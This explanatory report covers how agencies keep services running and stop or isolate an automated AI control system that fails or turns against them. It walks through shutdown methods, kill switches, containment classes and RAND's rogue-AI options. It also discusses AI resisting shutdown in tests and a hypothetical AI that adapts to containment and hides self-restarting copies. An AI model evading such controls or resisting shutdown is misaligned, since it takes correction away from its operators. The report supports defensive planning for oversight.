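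An agency has to plan for the hours it takes to restore service and for the weeks it may then run without remote control. Ukraine's crews needed a few hours to restore power, and an agency can rehearse an emergency of that length with the people on shift. Running for weeks without remote control requires more people, more vehicles and spare parts. SANS and E-ISAC advise operators to consider how many spare devices they would need. If an attacker ruined the controllers in all 2,000 signal cabinets and the region kept 100 spares, it could replace 5 percent of them before it had to wait for a manufacturer.

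### A second control room within two hours

NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008-2) covers part of this problem. It is a binding reliability standard for the organisations that operate and coordinate North America's high-voltage grid. If a main control centre stops working, its backup must be fully operating within two hours. The main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other. Each organisation must test the changeover every year, measure how long it takes and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. It must also keep a copy of its backup plan at both sites and specify who decides when to switch to the backup. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* still lists EOP-008-2.

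A crisis can worsen well within two hours. In 2003, the wider blackout began only 24 minutes after FirstEnergy's operators recognised their computer failure. The standard addresses this by requiring a written list of actions to manage the risk during the changeover. For a road authority, those actions would matter more than the backup centre itself. Stored timings and conflict monitors protect junctions from the first second, so a backup traffic centre that takes two hours to open may be adequate.

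The standard is written for cases where the first control centre has become unusable, such as after a fire or a power failure. It is less suited to a control system that runs but does the wrong thing. NERC requires a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main centre, but it doesn't require the two to use different software. If an update causes a fault in the signal AI and the backup centre has received the same update, staff who move there will find the same problem. The agency should keep at least one older, tested version of the AI model at the backup site and delay model updates there by a few weeks. It should still update the map of junctions at both sites without delay. The standard discourages an out-of-date backup for good reason, since a grid operator whose two centres show different switches could make a dangerous mistake.

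### Ranking requests at the inference service

Suppose the main model is off and the shared inference service still receives its usual 40,000 requests an hour. An older model can answer 5,400 of them, and 50 staff, taking five minutes a request, can answer another 600. Together they answer 6,000, or 15 percent, which leaves 34,000 requests unanswered each hour.

If the service kept taking requests in order of arrival, an emergency call received after one hour would join a queue of 34,000 and wait five hours and 40 minutes. The service therefore has to rank them. The ranking depends mainly on how soon a delay does harm and on whether the client has another way to get an answer. An invented mix of requests shows how this works:

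| Type of request | Received per hour | When delay starts to do harm | Answered per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call triage | 1,500 | Within minutes | 1,500 |
| Screening reports of unsafe water or buildings | 2,500 | Within hours | 2,500 |
| Checking benefit payments due that day | 6,000 | By the end of the day | 2,000 |
| Letters, summaries and general enquiries | 30,000 | After several days | 0 |

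The service handles the tasks in the table from the top down until it runs out of capacity. If a storm doubles the emergency calls to 3,000 an hour, the service must cut benefit checks by 1,500 an hour, to 500. The agency that pays the benefits should know this in advance, because it may prefer to pay everyone on time and check for errors later.

Before anything fails, the 12 client agencies have to agree on the order of priority and on each agency's share of the top rows. If each agency decides for itself what is urgent, everything will be marked urgent. The priority label should be attached to the connection a request arrives on, so that no AI has to read the request to rank it.

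Refused requests can cause a second failure. Many client programs resend a request that gets no answer. If they retried once a minute, the 34,000 requests refused in the first hour would produce 34,000 attempts a minute by the end of that hour, about 50 times the normal load. This might block even emergency requests. The fallback service should send client programs a waiting time before they retry, and the operator should be able to disconnect any that retry sooner.

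The older model also has to be independent enough of the main model to be trusted. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared suppliers, data sources and update channels can create a common weakness in otherwise unrelated organisations. Two models in one building can have the same problem. If somebody has corrupted a database that both of them consult, the older model will give the same bad advice. Before relying on it, staff can send it the test requests with known answers that they already use to check the main model.

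### Whether anyone can still do the work by hand

If the older model fails its tests, emergency call-takers have to rank calls themselves. Suppose this adds 40 seconds to each of 1,500 calls an hour. That is almost 17 extra hours of work every hour, so the emergency service needs 17 more call-takers. If call-takers are out of practice and ranking adds 80 seconds to each call, the service needs 34 more. A lack of practice can therefore do as much damage as a shortage of staff, and nobody would notice it while the AI was working.

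The refinery cases in Becht offer some practical evidence on how staff manage without their usual automation, though they concern preparation more than fading skills. At one refinery, every control screen went blank and there was no procedure to follow. Operators walked through the units to check whether they were running properly, and managers kept the outgoing shift on site. The screens came back after three hours, and Johns attributes the good outcome to luck.

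A later shift on a diesel unit had a written procedure and had practised it in tabletop drills. When the screens failed, the operators closed the fuel valves by hand, stopped the pumps and reduced the pressure. They described it as the least eventful emergency they had seen. Technicians restored the screens the next morning, and the unit was running again by the end of that day's shift.

These are one engineer's recollections, and the units differed, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that a few drills can make up for a lack of real emergencies, at least when the task is to shut something down in a known order. Judging a process without instruments is harder to rehearse. As far as Johns reports, the operators who misread the naphtha furnace weren't new to the job. He also writes that no procedure could cover every loss of control, so the agency has to rely on experienced people,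 and automation gradually reduces their number.

An agency can slow the loss of manual skills by making manual work part of the normal rota. Call-takers could rank calls without the AI for one shift a month, while a supervisor times them and compares their rankings with the AI's. Signal engineers could each write a timing plan by hand twice a year and run it at a real junction for a morning. This makes the work somewhat less efficient, and managers will be tempted to cancel it when the control room is busy. The supervisor's timings give them a reason to keep it, because a rise from 40 seconds to 60 per call means that the next outage will require 25 extra call-takers instead of 17.

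## Stopping or isolating the automated system

Fallback operation protects the public only if the AI it replaces can no longer interfere. Stored signal timings at a junction, for example, are of little use if the AI can still overwrite them. Staff have to stop the AI or cut it off from the equipment, and some ways of doing this are far more disruptive than others.

### Six steps, from a freeze to a power cut

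**Freezing new decisions** is the mildest step and disrupts very little. Staff tell the AI in the signal region to keep running but send no new timings. This can leave a bad command in force. If the AI has just cut the green at the motorway exit ramp to 12 seconds, a simple freeze keeps that setting and the queue still reaches the motorway. The freeze should therefore return each junction to its stored plan. A freeze works only if the AI's own software carries out the instruction, which staff can confirm by checking several cabinets ten minutes later for new timings.

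**Withdrawing the AI's credentials** means cancelling the passwords and digital keys that the local controllers check before they accept a command. Staff need a complete list of them. Any other program that uses the same account will also stop working. Many systems issue a temporary pass at login and don't check the password again until the pass expires. If a pass lasts an hour, the AI could send 12 more rounds of timings, or 24,000 timings in total, after staff cancel its password. Staff also have to end its open sessions, then try the old credentials from a test computer to check that a cabinet refuses them.

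**Blocking commands at the local controllers** works even if the AI or an intruder still has valid credentials. Each controller ignores the control centre and runs its stored plan. Applying the block to all 2,000 controllers is difficult. An order to block commands may not arrive if it is sent over the signal network, and crews would need 25 hours to turn a switch in every cabinet. The block also stops staff from controlling the signals remotely. To confirm that it works, staff send a harmless change to a few junctions and check on camera that nothing happens.

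**Halting the model** means stopping its program on the server. Staff need administrator access, and they first have to disable anything that would undo the halt, such as software that restarts a stopped program or a backup server that takes over when the main one stops responding. Halting also erases the program's working memory, which investigators may want. If staff have already cut the AI off from the junctions, they have time to copy that memory first. Staff no longer trust the server, so its list of running programs is weak evidence that the model has stopped. An electricity meter provides better evidence, because a machine running a large model uses much more power than an idle one.

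**Cutting the network** means unplugging the cables that connect the AI's server to everything else. Someone in the building needs a key and an accurate cable diagram that includes backup lines. Staff lose their remote view of the server, and if they unplug the wrong equipment, they also lose heartbeat signals and cameras across the region. Afterwards, they should test every known route to the server and confirm that none gets a reply.

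**Cutting the power** is the last resort. Batteries and generators start automatically when the mains supply fails, so someone has to disconnect them too. The same circuit may supply the cooling, the door locks or the control room's screens, and a sudden loss of power can corrupt stored data. Someone in the server room can see whether the machines are off, but the AI is still on the disk and may start again when the power returns. Staff should never cut the power to the signal cabinets themselves, which would leave the junctions dark.

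The duty engineer can order a freeze and send a technician to the server room at the same time. A freeze takes seconds to order but may fail, and the technician may need 20 minutes to get there. If the freeze works, the engineer can call the technician back.

At the shared inference service the same steps affect 12 client agencies:

| Step | What it disrupts | How staff confirm it |
|---|---|---|
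| Freeze new decisions | Client programs hold each answer until a person approves it | The answer to a test request waits for approval |
| Withdraw credentials | The model can't open the agencies' databases, so some answers get worse | A test request that needs a database fails |
| Block answers at one agency | That agency needs its fallback; the other 11 carry on | A test request through its connection gets no answer |
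| Halt the model | Capacity falls from 40,000 requests an hour to 6,000 | The main model answers no test requests and its machines use less power |
| Cut the network | The older model may go too, leaving 600 requests an hour answered by staff | An outside computer can't reach any server by any route |
| Cut the power | The same, with a slower restart | Someone in the machine room sees that the machines are off |

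Of the ways to stop or isolate the system, cutting the network harms emergency callers most. Staff can't answer all the emergency calls on their own, so call-takers must already be ranking calls themselves before anyone disconnects the network.

### How Facebook locked itself out

An independent stop can stop a system without going through that system or its network. During its outage on October 4, 2021, Facebook lost every remote route to its own machines at once. Its engineers were trying to restore a service, but an agency trying to stop one would have faced the same obstacles.

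Facebook's data centres communicate over a private fibre-optic backbone. According to the account the company published the day after the outage (Facebook, 2021), a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity during routine maintenance disconnected all the data centres instead. Facebook had a tool that should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses. If these servers can't reach the data centres, they stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet, because this usually means their connection is faulty. When the whole backbone went down, they all did this, so nobody could reach them even though they still worked.

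Engineers couldn't get into the data centres remotely because their usual access depended on the failed network. Their out-of-band access, a separate route meant for such emergencies, was also down, and Facebook doesn't explain why. Many internal tools for investigating outages had also stopped working without DNS.

Facebook had to send engineers to its data centres, where its own security slowed them down because the sites are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Once the engineers had restored the backbone, they couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden increase could have damaged electrical systems or caused more crashes. Facebook had practised for this by taking whole regions offline, but it had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone.

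Facebook considers the trade-off worthwhile, because strong security helps every day and an outage like this should be rare. That is reasonable for a social network, but an agency with six minutes before a queue reaches a motorway can't spend an hour getting through its own security. It could install a switch that can only return junctions to their stored plans. An intruder who reached the switch could cause delays but couldn't take over the signals, so the switch would need less protection than a router.

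An agency can look for weaknesses in its stop procedure by listing everything the procedure depends on. A stop button on an engineer's screen may need the login server, the signal network and DNS. Operators of a cloud-based inference service usually stop machines through the control plane, the part of the service through which administrators configure, start and stop everything else. If the control plane fails, a stop button that relies on it won't work, and calling the provider's emergency number will help only if someone there can switch off the machines another way.

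### A stop that needs no message

Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular authorisation from equipment under human control, with a check in their hardware that software can't override. The signal region could apply this idea by using a radio transmitter, separate from the signal network, to send every cabinet a coded permission once a minute. A cabinet would accept the AI's timings only if it had received a permission in the past three minutes.

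Staff would stop the AI by switching off the transmitter. All 2,000 junctions would return to their stored plans within three minutes, without needing a crew visit or a message that could get lost. At the exit ramp, this would leave staff about three of the six minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do.

A broken transmitter would have the same effect as a deliberate stop. Gruetzemacher wants systems to fail this way, disconnecting by default if the stop mechanism breaks or someone tampers with it. Facebook's DNS servers also disconnected by default, which caused a wider outage. A signal cabinet has a safe plan to fall back on, but emergency-call triage doesn't unless call-takers are ready to rank the calls. Without them, an automatic cut-off could be more dangerous than the fault that triggers it.

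### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose that stopping the signal AI costs the region $2 million an hour in delays, while leaving a truly uncontrolled system running costs $50 million over the same hour. If *p* is the probability that the system really is out of control, stopping pays when:

*p* × 50 million > 2 million, or *p* > 4%

The duty engineer can therefore be right to stop the AI while believing that it is probably fine. If the chance of a real emergency is exactly 4 percent, 25 stops will include, on average, 24 false alarms and one real emergency. The 25 stops together cost $50 million, the same as one uncontrolled hour.

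The two costs affect the threshold only through their ratio. If the damage would be $10 million instead of $50 million, the threshold rises to 20 percent. If the damage would be $50 million but the stop works only four times in five, the threshold rises from 4 percent to 5 percent. The engineer doesn't need to know whether a fault, an attack or the AI's own conduct is responsible, because *p* covers all three.

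The answer changes if staff can't quickly undo a stop. Suppose a reliable check takes ten minutes. If the system is out of control, it does $8.3 million of damage while staff wait for the result. Waiting avoids $0.3 million in delays, so it costs $8 million more than stopping at once. If the alarm is false, stopping at once costs $2 million for every hour until staff can restart the system.

| Time before staff can undo a mistaken stop | Cost of a mistaken stop | Stop before checking if *p* is above |
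|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $0.3 million | 4% |
| 1 hour | $2 million | 20% |
| 24 hours | $48 million | 86% |

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI has stopped obeying its operators. The engineer should withdraw its credentials at once if restoring them takes ten minutes, but should wait for the check before cutting the power if a restart takes a day. The table assumes that damage builds up evenly. If most of the damage comes early, as when cars stop on a motorway, waiting ten minutes does much more harm, so the engineer should act at a lower level of suspicion than the table gives.

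The case for another check is strongest when a step can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a model, although the damage from an uncontrolled system may also be permanent. An agency can avoid much of this problem by keeping copies of the model and choosing reversible ways to stop the system.

If stopping the service endangers life, the agency has to compare the deaths expected from stopping with those expected from continuing. Suppose that halting the inference service without warning would cause one death an hour on average, because urgent callers wait too long, while an uncontrolled service would cause ten. Stopping is then justified if the probability that the service is uncontrolled exceeds 10 percent. If call-takers are already ranking calls themselves, stopping might cause only 0.1 deaths an hour, which would lower the threshold to 1 percent. Preparing for a stop therefore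 reduces the harm it causes and justifies stopping on weaker evidence.

Nobody can precisely estimate the numbers behind a decision to halt the model, and a duty officer has no time to try. The agency should make rough estimates beforehand and turn them into a short rule, such as "Warn the call-takers, wait for them to confirm that they have taken over, then halt the model."

### Quick resets and authorised escalation

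Gruetzemacher argues that responders should choose how to contain a loss of control based on its cause. His framework is for catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly, but the same reasoning applies to smaller incidents.

For accidental cases, he recommends circuit breakers, which automatically interrupt a process and allow a quick reset. For example, US stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall, and a nuclear reactor shuts down when its readings leave the safe range. He expects an accident to end once something separates the systems involved. In a single organisation, a circuit breaker might be an automatic kill switch or a limit on how fast an AI can make decisions.

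An AI that works against its operators could adapt to each measure, and a quick reset would give it another chance. For these adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher recommends that responders escalate from isolating particular systems to disrupting networks and then to shutting down infrastructure. Each step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in force until responders verify that the threat is gone.

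He sorts the measures into three classes:

- **Class 0** stays within a single facility, for example by isolating a server.
- **Class 1** restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down a cloud provider's data centres in one region or cutting parts of a network.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as power across a wide area, and accepts catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

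Halting the signal AI or cutting the power to its server is a Class 0 measure.

Responders choose a class by comparing the damage from the incident with the damage from containment. The two should be roughly the same size before responders act. This resembles the stop-or-wait calculation, but for Class 2 Gruetzemacher also requires extremely high confidence and the highest political approval. He concedes that such confidence may not come quickly.

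Containment doesn't remove the cause, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to eliminate the threat before they lift any restrictions. Otherwise, they would face the same threat again. After an accident, this may be as simple as disabling the mechanism that let several AI systems coordinate. In a hypothetical adversarial case, an AI might have hidden copies of itself on other devices, with a program that restarts them when news reports show that restrictions are easing. He suggests restarting systems in a diagnostic safe mode. Replacing all the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage is close to existential.

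To use the framework, responders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell. An agency can partly avoid this problem by stopping the system quickly, as if the cause were an accident, and restarting it slowly, as if the cause were an adversary.

This caution is expensive when the cause is an ordinary fault. At $2 million an hour, keeping the signal AI off for one extra day costs $48 million. A sensible compromise would allow a quick restart only when engineers have found a specific fault and shown that fixing it ends the problem.

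### RAND's last-resort options

Switching off its own server wouldn't help an agency against an AI that had copied itself around the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice if such an AI threatened humanity.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power lines. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, according to Vermeer. Even then, the attack might fail, because a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold and data centres may have similar protection. The attack could also cripple the power grid that people need to survive, and other countries could mistake it for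 a nuclear first strike and retaliate.

The second is to shut down the internet. Facebook's servers accidentally stopped advertising the routes that led to them, and the large networks at the internet's core could do the same on purpose. But the US government would have to control most of those networks at the same time, and many are abroad. Disabling the root servers at the top of the DNS looks easier, since nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead of DNS.

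Crews could also physically disconnect the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchange points and key groups of undersea cables, which would probably disrupt most traffic. Traffic could still take other routes, including satellites and private cables. None of these methods would remove the AI, and people would have to search for it without the internet while finance, public safety and traffic control were also disrupted.

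The third measure is to release other AI programs. Some would copy themselves to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other two measures, but highly speculative. A program able to defeat a rogue AI might need as much independence as its target, and could also escape control. Gruetzemacher would use such programs later, to remove an AI that responders have already contained, because the programs can't quickly cut off its power or computers.

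Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. If authorities know which machines the AI is using, he thinks they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. A road authority might have no say in that decision, but its signals would lose power too. It would then need police officers and public announcements, as in any large power cut.

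### Would a built-in kill switch work?

Several US politicians want AI developers to build shutdown mechanisms, usually called kill switches, into their most powerful models. Giella defines the term broadly to include both an emergency shutdown and a control that revokes an AI's internet access.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates questioned the focus on kill switches in an NBC interview on September 27, 2026. He said that AI systems don't yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down, and that people who misuse AI are the more urgent danger. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gates wants the government to require monitoring, safeguards and records that show the authorities how people use the models. But he also said, "I would never want to say I'm against a kill switch," according to EURweb's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Cause a Billion Deaths*.

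The Hugging Face intrusion supports his argument for records, even though AI agents carried it out. OpenAI took a week to trace the intrusion to the agents, and a faster way to shut them down wouldn't have helped during that time.

It is harder to judge how long his point about shutdown will hold. Some AI models have acted against shutdown instructions in tests, but researchers disagree about whether the models aimed to keep running or were confused about which instruction took priority. Either way, a model that ignores an instruction to stop has no obvious way to prevent a technician from unplugging the only server it runs on.

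Security practitioners raise more practical objections in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, worries that if a developer suddenly withdrew a model, every organisation that depended on it could lose its service.

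Wilson's objection is strong against a switch for all AI, but much weaker against a switch for one system listed in a good inventory. The signal region, for example, knows where its AI runs. Barlet's objection matters more to the inference service. If the service uses a supplier's model and the supplier shuts it down because of trouble elsewhere, 12 agencies stop getting answers even though nothing is wrong with their system. The service needs an alternative model from a different supplier, and its current supplier should have to warn it before a shutdown whenever possible.

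Supporters think developers should be able to shut down their AI systems before they need to. Congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, argues that AI now takes actions, including in transportation, and can resist human intervention, Giella reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most AI laboratories can already shut their systems down but that lawmakers may need to require it, according to the Romanian news report *„Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur”* from Antena 3. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would set a minimum standard for emergencies and give customers something they could verify, but wouldn't make AI secure by itself.

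An agency can ask its supplier to demonstrate the shutdown switch on a live system, and should run the same test on its own system, because an untested switch may depend on the network or login server that has failed. In a 2026 survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has a reason to publicise such a gap.

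## Escalating and reporting: who is told and who takes charge

A duty engineer can stop the AI without asking anyone, but has to tell others soon afterwards. The police may need to direct traffic, for example, and another agency may be running the same model without knowing that it has failed. An escalation plan specifies who is told about an incident, how soon, and which decisions they take over.

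### From the control room to the head of government

An agency has to set the first thresholds itself. For the two invented systems, they might look like this:

| Who hears about it | Threshold in the signal region | Threshold at the shared inference service | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | A readback fails at one junction | Test requests get more wrong answers than usual | 1 minute |
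| Agency head | The duty engineer stops the AI, or 50 junctions ignore commands | The duty officer cuts off a client agency, or call-takers start ranking calls themselves | 15 minutes |
| Sector regulator | Loss of control lasts 30 minutes, or a dangerous junction has no protection | A wrong or missing answer may have harmed someone | 1 hour |
| National cyber agency | Logs are altered, an unknown account appears, or the cause is still unknown after an hour | The same | At once |
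| Head of government's crisis staff | Fallback operation can't protect life, or other regions report the same failure | The same | At once |

Most of these thresholds depend on effects that staff can observe, because staff may not know the cause for days. The one-hour limit on an unknown cause is especially useful because, without it, each person on shift could reasonably wait for a little more evidence, and nobody would tell the national agency until someone had a theory about the cause.

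The duty engineer can't see whether other regions have the same problem. Only a national body that receives reports from several regions can notice a pattern, so the agency should call that body before it is sure the incident is serious.

If someone on the list doesn't answer within five minutes, the caller should call the next level. The duty engineer keeps the authority to stop the AI throughout the incident. An agency head can send more staff or speak to the mayor, but the engineer shouldn't need their approval to stop the AI.

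The highest levels of escalation matter less when a failure is very large, because everyone notices it. The FAA's ground stop in November 2026, for example, led to an emergency meeting at the White House. A signal failure in one region would not get that attention unless somebody reported it.

### The six-level US severity scale

US federal agencies rate cyber incidents from zero to five. Matthews describes the levels in plain words in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The examples in the last column are invented and show one possible reading of the scale.

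| Level | Meaning | Example for traffic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | One screen freezes |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | One junction ignores commands |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | An intruder may have reached the AI's server, and all 2,000 junctions are on stored plans |
| 3, orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on public safety, national security or the economy | An intruder leaves every junction flashing and ambulances arrive late |
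| 4, red | Expected to have significant consequences | Several states lose control of their signals on the same day |
| 5, black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | The same attack also cuts power and water to millions of people |

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft of the federal government's main plan for cyber incidents, applies to incidents at level two or above. Those at level three or above count as "significant" and may lead to the creation of a special coordinating group. On federal networks, an incident that meets the separate legal threshold for a "major incident" also counts as significant.

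The scale has no figures for deaths, dollars or hours. CISA describes it as a qualitative baseline for discussion and notes that the same incident could rate differently in two sectors. Several sectors have their own versions. This flexibility suits officials comparing a hospital with a pipeline, but one duty officer could put a signal failure at level two while another puts the same failure at level three.

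Under the draft plan, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group, a committee run from the White House, agree on the incident's severity level. If they can't agree, the National Security Council decides. The duty officer doesn't have to set the level, and can best help by reporting facts that affect it, such as how many junctions have failed, whether ambulances are late and how long the fallback will last.

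### Who takes charge in the United States

The special group for significant incidents is the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. It brings together the federal agencies working on one incident so that they agree on priorities and don't get in each other's way. Four kinds of work continue under it:

- CISA leads technical help to the affected organisation and looks for others at risk.
- The Department of Justice and the FBI lead the investigation of whoever is responsible, and efforts to disrupt them.
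- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.
- The affected organisation runs its own response.

A federal agency that loses control of its inference service remains responsible for leading and paying for the response, in coordination with CISA. A city's road department also stays in charge of its signals. The plan is voluntary for organisations outside the federal government, and CISA sends them technical help on request. A state governor can also call on the National Guard.

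The group can form at the request of the National Security Council, the Cyber Response Group, or any two agencies in the Cyber Response Group. It must also form if a significant incident hits infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has listed because a cyber incident there could have catastrophic regional or national effects. A road authority should find out in advance whether any of its equipment is on that list.

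All this comes from a plan that CISA hasn't finished. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) gave the end of 2024 as the publication date for the final version. CISA instead released a draft that December, and public comments closed on February 14, 2025, according to its *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Matthews still described the plan as a draft in late November 2026, so the first version, from 2016, remains the published one. The delay probably matters little for the basic division of work, which comes from a 2016 presidential directive.

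DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reported on November 10 that CISA has written staff guidance describing the information senior officials should have on serious threats, the country's readiness and CISA's capacity to act. An agency reporting a failure can prepare for similar questions by keeping a one-page summary of what the system does, who depends on it and what help it needs.

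The help may be slow to arrive. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk*, and by September 2026 at least 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearances or other final steps. There could also be many precautionary calls. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites a CISA estimate that about 316,000 organisations would fall under a pending reporting law. If each made one call a year, CISA would receive about 870 a day. An agency should still call early, but its plan shouldn't depend on an expert arriving that morning.

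A smaller problem is that the draft plan lists two different telephone numbers for reporting incidents to CISA, so the agency should call both before it needs them.

### Does a plan for cyberattacks cover a failure with no attacker?

The US plan defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, or of infrastructure that computers control. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it can include a software fault. If a fault stops 2,000 junctions from accepting commands, the event qualifies because the control system is no longer available to its operators.

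But most of the work that follows assumes an adversary. The FBI's tasks include identifying and disrupting the people responsible. If the cause is a fault, there is nobody to pursue. If the cause is the AI's own conduct, investigators need to question the company that built the model. The draft includes technology companies as sources of expertise, but it has no instructions for when a company's product is the suspected cause.

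The plan also excludes physical consequences. Officials handle those through the general arrangements for domestic emergencies, usually with a separate coordination group. In the signal region, one group would deal with the AI's server and another with stranded ambulances. This could work well, because the second group doesn't need to know the cause. But the two groups have to exchange information constantly, since each extra day the server stays off requires police to keep directing traffic at junctions.

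CISA may be less likely to help after a fault than after an attack. Its October 2026 strategy calls for less emphasis on "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA wants to concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage, which is reasonable for an agency short of staff. A regional traffic failure could rank low if no attacker caused it, and also because other failures could do more damage.

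Australia plans to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, where the nearest category is a cyber incident. In the Open Forum article *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that this category doesn't fit when a model evades its operators and copies itself, because nobody has compromised the system. Officials who treat the event as a cyber incident may bring in the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions.

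Their objection is strongest for an AI that spreads across the internet and weaker for one that runs infrastructure, because operators whose commands no longer work have lost the use of their system whatever the cause. In both cases, as they point out, AI developers and data-centre operators mostly don't know the people who manage Australia's emergencies, and a crisis is a bad time for them to meet. An agency can handle this by listing its AI supplier and data centre as participants in the response from the start, so nobody has to classify the incident before calling them.

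### Britain, the European Union and China

The British government gives each type of emergency a lead department and brings ministers and officials together in a crisis committee, COBR, when one needs central coordination. The National Cyber Security Centre separately ranks cyber incidents in six categories, the highest being a national cyber emergency. The lead-department system suits a failure of unknown cause. For example, the transport department can manage a loss of traffic signals from the first hour, and the cyber centre can join without taking over.

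In the European Union, national governments lead the response. The NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for important services, requires each country to have a team that receives reports and helps with incidents. The directive also created a network of national cyber-crisis authorities for incidents too large for one country to handle. Operators must report serious disruptions even if no attack caused them. In the first report, the operator must state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act, so it can report before it knows the cause.

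China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as an area for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services, which define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and divide incident handling into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

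Grundy and Sadler may give China too much credit when they call it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Zhang and colleagues write that much of the technical work remains to be done, and that current Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Listing AI incidents in the national plan also doesn't establish whom a traffic engineer in Hangzhou should call. But it does settle that such incidents belong in the plan, which is still undecided in Australia.

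### The reporting clocks for a failure at 08:00

An agency escalates an incident to get help, while reporting laws mainly ensure that governments find out about it. Reporting deadlines vary widely, and some laws apply to the AI's developer instead of the agency that uses it.

Suppose an automated control system fails at 08:00 on a Monday and staff notice at once. At 14:00 they find evidence of unauthorised access, and the AI's supplier learns that its model has put lives at risk. The table shows the deadline for a first report under each set of rules, assuming the rules cover both the organisation and the incident.

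| Rules | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's event-reporting standard | Operators of staffed grid control centres, after 30 minutes without monitoring or control | Tuesday, 16:00 | In force |
| CIRCIA, the US cyber incident reporting law | Infrastructure operators | Thursday, 14:00 | Duties not yet in force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable AI models | Tuesday, 14:00, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
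| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | Thursday, 14:00 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Operators of important services, including many road authorities | Tuesday, 08:00, with more detail by Thursday, 08:00 | In force through national laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Wednesday, 14:00, for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Rules for high-risk systems postponed in 2026 |
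| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of the most capable models who sign it | Wednesday, 14:00, for the same kind of disruption | Voluntary |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules of 2025 | Operators of critical information infrastructure | Monday, 09:00 | In force |

The NERC rule is the only one written specifically for loss of view and loss of control. The Department of Energy's *DOE 417 Form* lists the trigger as "complete loss of monitoring or control capability" for at least 30 continuous minutes, which excludes partial failures. FirstEnergy's 2003 failure might not have qualified, because its operators lost their alarms but could still send commands.

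NERC's reporting deadline runs from when the operator recognises that the event has met the threshold, which here is 08:30. *Requirements and Measurements*, which sets out what NERC's emergency standards require, gives the operator 24 hours or until 16:00 on the next business day, whichever is later. If the failure happened on a Friday, the report could arrive at 16:00 on Monday, 80 hours after control was lost. For some other grid emergencies, the Department of Energy requires a report within one hour or six, according to the instructions for its *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. Operators can send NERC the department's form in place of NERC's own, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*.

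CIRCIA will cover far more organisations, but its duties depend on a rule that CISA has not yet published. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, after missing its September target, and that it was still under review on November 11. Federal civilian agencies must already report cyber incidents under other rules, but reporting to CISA remains voluntary for most other organisations.

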